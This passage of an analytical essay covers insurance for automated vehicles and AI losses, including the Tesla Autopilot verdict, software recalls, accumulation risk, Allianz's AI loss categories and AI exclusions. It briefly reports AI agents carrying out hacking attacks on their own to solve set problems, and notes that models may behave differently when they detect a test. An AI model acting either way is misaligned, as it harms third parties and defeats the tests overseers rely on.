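The insurer may find it harder to recover the money, because it needs data from the car. Allchorne (2026), in *What data will insurers need to handle automated vehicle claims?*, advises insurers to ask only for a core set of data where possible. The core set may be enough to show whether the car was driving itself, but proving a software defect could take much more data.

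The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps the insurer's liability and replaces the government's list of automated vehicles with an authorisation system. To qualify, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road. The government must write its safety principles so that authorised cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Every authorised car also needs a company responsible for keeping it up to this standard. According to the Act's official notes, drivers are immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself.

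Authorisation resembles the certificate that Allianz proposed, but it relieves victims of having to prove negligence, which the certificate would have required.

Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in operation. The government cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved the safety principles. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that they would come before it in 2027. CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects the full system in the second half of that year. As of June 2026 the government had not listed any vehicles under the older Act either, according to Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) in *Automated vehicles*, so the insurer's duty to pay did not yet apply to any car.

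### A Florida jury divides the blame

Allianz expected liability to move to manufacturers because the human would often be "out of the loop". In Benavides v. Tesla, a jury held Tesla partly liable even though a human was still at the wheel.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped a phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

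In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These sums are Tesla's third of about $129 million, because Florida generally makes each party pay only for its own share of the fault. Under the joint and several liability that Allianz wanted for uncertified systems, the victims could have claimed the whole amount from Tesla. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages.

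The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three features: a restriction keeping Autopilot to suitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braking for obstacles outside its lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that McGee overrode the car's safety systems by accelerating. It adds that a car that brakes for obstacles beside the road may also brake for ones that do not exist and be hit from behind. This is a reasonable objection to the third feature, but it does not apply to keeping Autopilot off unsuitable roads.

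An association of American insurers signed the same brief. Motor insurers save money when a manufacturer pays part of a claim, but the association's members also insure businesses against liability.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeal court to reverse it, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

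The British rule would not have helped these victims, because it covers only cars that nobody needs to monitor. They would have had to claim against McGee for negligence or Tesla for a defective product. Crashes involving the partly automated cars that people can buy still lead to the old arguments about fault.

### Recalls by software update

A recall like the one Allianz feared had already happened with a mechanical part. Airbags made by the Japanese supplier Takata could explode and spray metal at drivers. Some twenty carmakers had to recall about 67 million of them in the United States alone, and garages had to replace each one by hand.

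Software is much cheaper to fix than hardware. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million American cars because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent most of the cars the fix over the air. In 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 driverless cars after several had hit gates and chains. It had already installed the new software when it announced the recall.

A cheap software fix may not work well. Four months after the Tesla recall, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the update worked, because cars that had received it were still crashing. Updates also have to be installed to help, which is why the British law penalises owners who ignore critical ones.

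Taking the cars off the road may cost more than repairing them. In October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had hit first. Cruise fixed the software in 950 cars, but California had already suspended its permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business a year later. Allianz was right that one accident could affect an entire fleet, but the repair was a small part of the loss. If several carmakers license the same driving software, one fault could stop all their cars at once.

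### Three pedestrians or one passenger

Allianz also asks whether a car should run over three pedestrians or sacrifice its only passenger to save them. It cites *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, a 2016 study in *Science* by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who ran six online surveys with 1,928 participants in the United States. In one survey, 76% said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But participants preferred to buy a car that would protect its passengers. They were also much less willing to buy a driverless car if the government required it to sacrifice passengers to save more people.

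The surveys show what people say about an imaginary car that knows exactly who will die, whereas real cars work with uncertain information and can usually brake. The claims and recalls described here arose from more ordinary failures. Neither the Waymo collisions with gates and chains nor the Tesla crash in Key Largo involved a choice between lives.

Lawmakers have mostly avoided ranking potential crash victims. Since 2021, German law has required driverless cars to put human life above property and forbidden them to weigh lives by personal characteristics. Allchorne and colleagues list ten draft principles for Britain, under which cars should respond to hazards early and take particular care around vulnerable road users, but none specifies whom to save.

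Allianz suggests that if exact rules covered every situation and cars followed them, there would be "no need for insurance". But a car that follows every rule can still burst a tyre or be hit by a human driver. Allianz also thinks passengers would need new cover against cars designed to sacrifice them. The British Act already provides much of this, because the insurer must pay for injured passengers as well as pedestrians, and neither has to show why the car swerved.

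## How insurers classify and cover AI losses

Insurers use the term accumulation for many insured losses arising from one cause. The recall across several carmakers that Allianz feared would be an example. Allianz wrote that AI could lead to accumulation if the same programming error or attack hit many machines, or if one machine repeated the same mistake.

Insurers can absorb many separate losses far more easily than one shared loss. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing €1 million in any year. It should expect to pay about €10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than €20 million less than once in 500 years. If all 1,000 companies depend on the same software and fail together, then on average it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs about fifty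 times as much capital to survive its worst year.

### The loss figures of 2018

Allianz illustrated the danger with scenarios of a global cyber-attack costing more than $50 billion and a half-day cloud outage costing $850 million. Both figures come from Cyence, a company that models cyber risk, and neither scenario involves AI.

The larger figure is for an attack on a cloud provider. In *Extreme cyber-attack could cost as much as Superstorm Sandy* (2017), Lloyd's, the London insurance market, imagined activists tampering with the software that runs a provider's cloud, so that many customers' servers fail at once. The average loss in an extreme case was $53 billion, within a range of $15 billion to $121 billion. Insurers would have paid only $8.1 billion of that average. Lloyd's left out injuries and property damage, which would matter more if the software controlled machines.

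The $850 million is the estimated loss from an outage of more than 12 hours that affects 50,000 companies in finance, healthcare and retail, an average of $17,000 per company. It covers only North America, according to an article that Allianz (2018) published with that year's Risk Barometer, its annual survey of business risks. Cyence expected another $700 million of losses in Europe, but Allianz left that figure out of the AI report.

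In July 2024 a software error spread in the way Allianz had described, although AI played no part. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. It expected cyber insurance to cover 10% to 20% of that.

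### The policies Allianz expected

In 2018 Allianz predicted that insurers would adapt their policies and create new ones. It wanted better cover for cyber-attacks, business interruption, product recalls and damage to reputation. Business interruption insurance traditionally pays for income lost after physical damage, such as damage from a fire, but a software failure can stop a company's work without causing any physical damage.

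The prediction about cyber insurance has held up well. Lloyd's put the worldwide market at $3–3.5 billion in 2017, and the reinsurer Munich Re estimated it at $15 billion for 2024. Some of Allianz's other ideas were more speculative, such as income protection for people who lose their jobs to automation and cover for entrepreneurs who start new businesses. Allianz also suggested that companies might insure themselves against breaking data protection rules. Such insurance can cover legal costs, but many European countries do not allow it to cover the fines.

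In all these predictions, Allianz assumed that insurers would offer more cover. It did not discuss whether they might exclude AI losses from the policies they already sold.

### Four categories of AI loss

By 2026, Allianz had actual AI claims to classify. On 19 November that year, it published a report that Allianz Commercial lists as "Artificial intelligence: loss scenarios and claims developments". The report divides AI losses into four categories, which Allianz wants to use across all its types of insurance. Allianz's press release, carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), defines the categories by the part AI played in the loss.

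In a direct AI loss, the main cause of the harm is a wrong action, decision, recommendation or output by the AI system. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, gives the example of a truck crash in which the victim claims that a driver-assistance system failed to detect a vehicle in its blind spot.

An AI-related loss comes from a wider management, legal or reputational problem in which AI is an important factor. Allianz's main example is "AI washing", where a company exaggerates what its AI can do and its shareholders sue. This can happen even if the AI made no mistake or, in an extreme case, does not exist. If sued, the company may claim on its directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which covers company leaders against claims over how they ran the business.

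Allianz calls a loss "AI-accelerated" when criminals use AI to make an attack or fraud more effective. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong fell for a deepfake video call, which cost the firm £20 million. Fraudsters impersonated executives long before AI, but an employee who doubts an email may still trust a familiar face on a video call.

AI-dependency losses begin with a cause other than AI, such as a power cut or a cyber-attack, and grow because the company relies on AI and has no good fallback. Allianz handled a claim from a large retailer whose supply chain platform went down. The retailer used AI on the platform for forecasting, stock and warehouse work, so its distribution centres had to go back to paper. Staff picked the wrong products and deliveries were late. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's new centre for AI risks and claims, said dependence on AI contributed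 more to the loss than the outage did.

That judgment is hard to check. A warehouse that ran on conventional software would also have gone back to paper. To measure AI's share, Allianz would have to estimate how much faster the retailer would have recovered with an older system. Without that estimate, the category could include almost any long computer failure at a company that uses AI.

Some events could fit more than one category. According to Börse Online, Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that AI agents had carried out hacking attacks on their own to solve problems their developers had set. Under Allianz's definitions, these attacks seem to count as a direct loss, because the system took a wrong action and no criminal was using it. But the victim's insurer would see a break-in and probably record it as an ordinary cyber claim.

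### From social concerns to causes of loss

The 2026 categories sort claims, so they are more useful for deciding which policy pays than the 2018 report's five areas of concern, which sort the problems that AI might create for society. The truck crash would fall under both safety and liability in the 2018 scheme. Deepfake fraud partly fits software accessibility, which dealt with misuse of freely available tools. AI washing has no obvious place, since accountability in 2018 meant explaining a system's decisions, not telling investors the truth about it. The retailer's outage fits none of the five areas, though Allianz described cloud failures elsewhere in the report.

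Shared failure is a concern in both reports. Michael Bruch, one of the two experts named in the 2018 report, now heads risk consulting advisory services at Allianz Commercial. "An issue with one model could become a worldwide issue," Bruch said in 2026. The 2018 report's warning was about identical programs or machines. Today a bank's chatbot and a hospital's note-taking tool may look unrelated but run on the same language model in the same data centre, so an insurer may not notice that it has covered the same risk twice.

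*Nach Allianz* (Herrmann, 2026), published four days after the report, described another insurer's warning about the same concern and a study that found similar weaknesses in different AI systems. If AI systems do share weaknesses, companies that buy from different developers would be less protected than they expect.

In 2018 Allianz also hoped that AI would help insurers find accumulations of cyber risk. Eight years later, according to Hinton, the company reported that most insurers were not yet equipped to track claims caused by AI.

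### Losses are still small

AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers, according to Allianz's account of current claims data. Allianz is tracking claims worth millions of euros, including vehicle accidents and shareholder lawsuits, and mentions industry losses of about $100 million, which Hinton takes as the possible cost of each case. Allianz's press release says that "these cases" could lead to "total insurance industry losses" of that size. This seems to mean a total for all the cases, but it could also mean the combined payout by all insurers in a single case.

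Either way, the sum is modest for commercial insurance. In October 2026 Allianz Commercial published an analysis of almost 8,000 business interruption claims from the previous five years, together worth almost €7 billion.

Daum calls the confirmed AI losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg", because insurers record many AI losses under cyber, D&O, product liability or crime insurance. Employees may also use AI tools without approval, leaving no record of AI's role. Reclassifying the misfiled claims would show whether losses that look unrelated have the same cause, which insurers worried about accumulation need to know. It would not increase an insurer's total losses, because the insurer has already received those claims and may have paid them.

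Incidents and lawsuits provide the stronger evidence that losses will grow. The AI Risk Initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded 179 AI incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. These counts cover reported events, so they also reflect how many people use AI and how closely journalists watch it. They do not show how much the incidents cost or whether anyone had insurance.

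American investors filed seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023 and 16 in 2025, then 22 in the first eight months of 2026. At that pace, 2026 would end with 33, about twice the previous year's total. But Hinton attributes the earlier counts to Cornerstone Research and the latest to The D&O Diary, a specialist blog, and the two may define an AI-related case differently. By the middle of 2026, artists and media companies had also brought 115 intellectual property lawsuits against AI developers. Most companies that only use AI do not face that risk.

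Another reason to expect more claims is that even a small error rate produces many errors when a system makes many decisions. If a company uses a system for two million decisions a year and it gets one in a thousand wrong, it will make 2,000 errors. How many of them lead to claims depends on whether someone catches them in time.

### What the Risk Barometer measures

AI ranks much higher as a worry than as a cause of loss. In the 2018 Allianz Risk Barometer, which asks risk professionals to choose the most important risks to business, "new technologies" came seventh, up from tenth a year earlier (Allianz, 2018). The category received 15% of responses, according to Insurance Journal's *Cyber Incidents Most Feared BI Trigger for Global Companies* (2018).

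AI rose from tenth place to second in the *Allianz Risk Barometer 2026*, a survey of 3,338 respondents in 97 countries (Allianz Commercial, 2026). It received 32% of responses, behind cyber incidents with 42%.

The category that ranked tenth in 2025 was still called "new technologies". Allianz attributes the jump to the way small errors multiply when AI is part of everyday work, but the new name may also have attracted votes. The 2018 and 2026 results are even less comparable. Brokers and insurance experts also take part, so the survey doesn't reflect only the views of companies that buy insurance.

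### Silent policies, exclusions and AI insurance

Many policies still do not mention AI, which often means they cover it. If a law firm files citations that a chatbot invented and loses its client's case, the client can sue for negligence. The firm's professional liability insurance would usually cover the claim, as it would for any other careless mistake, but the insurer may never have included that risk in its pricing.

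Insurers had the same problem with cyber-attacks. In 2017, the NotPetya malware damaged thousands of computers at the drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied because Russia was behind the malware. American courts sided with Merck, and the remaining insurers settled in 2024. Lloyd's now requires policies to state whether they cover cyber losses.

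Some insurers are now excluding AI losses from their policies. In 2025, W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted what it called an absolute exclusion for directors and officers (D&O), professional and fiduciary liability insurance. It removes cover for claims that arise from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone, including people outside the insured company.

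The clause would affect most of Allianz's four categories. An adviser's insurance would no longer cover a claim from a client who lost money because of the adviser's AI-generated recommendation. Lawsuits over AI washing would lose cover too, because the clause extends to a company's statements about its AI. The clause could also apply when shareholders sued directors for failing to stop a fraud, even if only the fraudster used AI. The retailer's outage is less clear, because if investors sued over the lack of a fallback, the insurer would have to argue that the claim arose from the use of AI and not from the original failure.

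American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, so AI would not have to be the main cause of a loss for the exclusion to apply. An engineer might use a chatbot to summarise a soil survey, then make a separate mistake in calculating the foundations. The insurer would normally have to prove that the exclusion applied, but the engineer could face a dispute over cover as well as the client's lawsuit.

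Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, took a narrower approach. Its optional exclusions for general liability policies became available in January 2026 and apply only to generative AI, which it defines by the ability to create content or responses. A camera system that only detects obstacles would probably remain covered. It will be harder to tell whether the exclusions apply to a robot that uses a language model to decide how to respond to obstacles.

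In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions. But AIG told the newspaper that it had no plans to introduce its own at that time.

Other insurers sell separate AI policies. Munich Re has done so since 2018, the year of the AGCS report. Typically, the insurer tests the system, agrees on a minimum level of performance, and pays if the system falls below it. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a related product in 2025 with underwriters at Lloyd's. The product covers legal claims and other losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected.

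Such policies mainly cover direct losses. They also depend on tests of the model, which are unreliable if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in the United States, links its insurance to an audit against its own safety standard. This resembles the certification that Allianz proposed, but a private company sets the standard and the certificate doesn't change anyone's liability in court.

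Insurers have little past experience of AI losses on which to base prices. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's, asked its members for their opinions on possible AI losses, including those from wrong advice to clients, because it lacked market data on AI risks and claims. An insurer that specialises in AI may also be the most exposed to accumulation, where many customers claim at once, since many of its customers could depend on the same few models. It can limit its losses by capping its total payout, but customers then have less cover when they all need it at once.

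### The insurers' own interest

Insurers can profit from concern about AI. AXA XL, a large corporate insurer, called AI an existential risk for businesses, according to Intelligent Insurer's *AI poses existential risk for enterprise organisations*. In 2024, it had already introduced an extension to its cyber insurance for generative AI risks. Allianz and The D&O Diary surveyed 250 industry professionals and found that 86% expected AI claims to have a major impact on D&O insurance. These respondents know the market well, but many probably stand to gain from selling more D&O insurance.

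An insurer can profit from excluding AI losses even if it wants to sell AI insurance, so the withdrawal of cover does not settle this objection. It can remove AI from a general policy without lowering the price, then sell AI cover separately. Cyber insurance developed partly in this way, as insurers excluded cyber losses from other policies while the separate market grew.

A better test of whether insurers are mainly exaggerating the danger to sell policies is how much risk they will keep. If they were, they should be eager to offer large amounts of cover to many users of the same model. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. This caution suggests that insurers really do fear many simultaneous losses,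 though it does not show how likely such an event is.

Allianz also reported that AI is not yet among the 20 largest causes of loss, which weakens its own sales pitch. Companies buying insurance today have more reason to check whether their next renewal excludes AI losses than to fear that there are already many AI claims.
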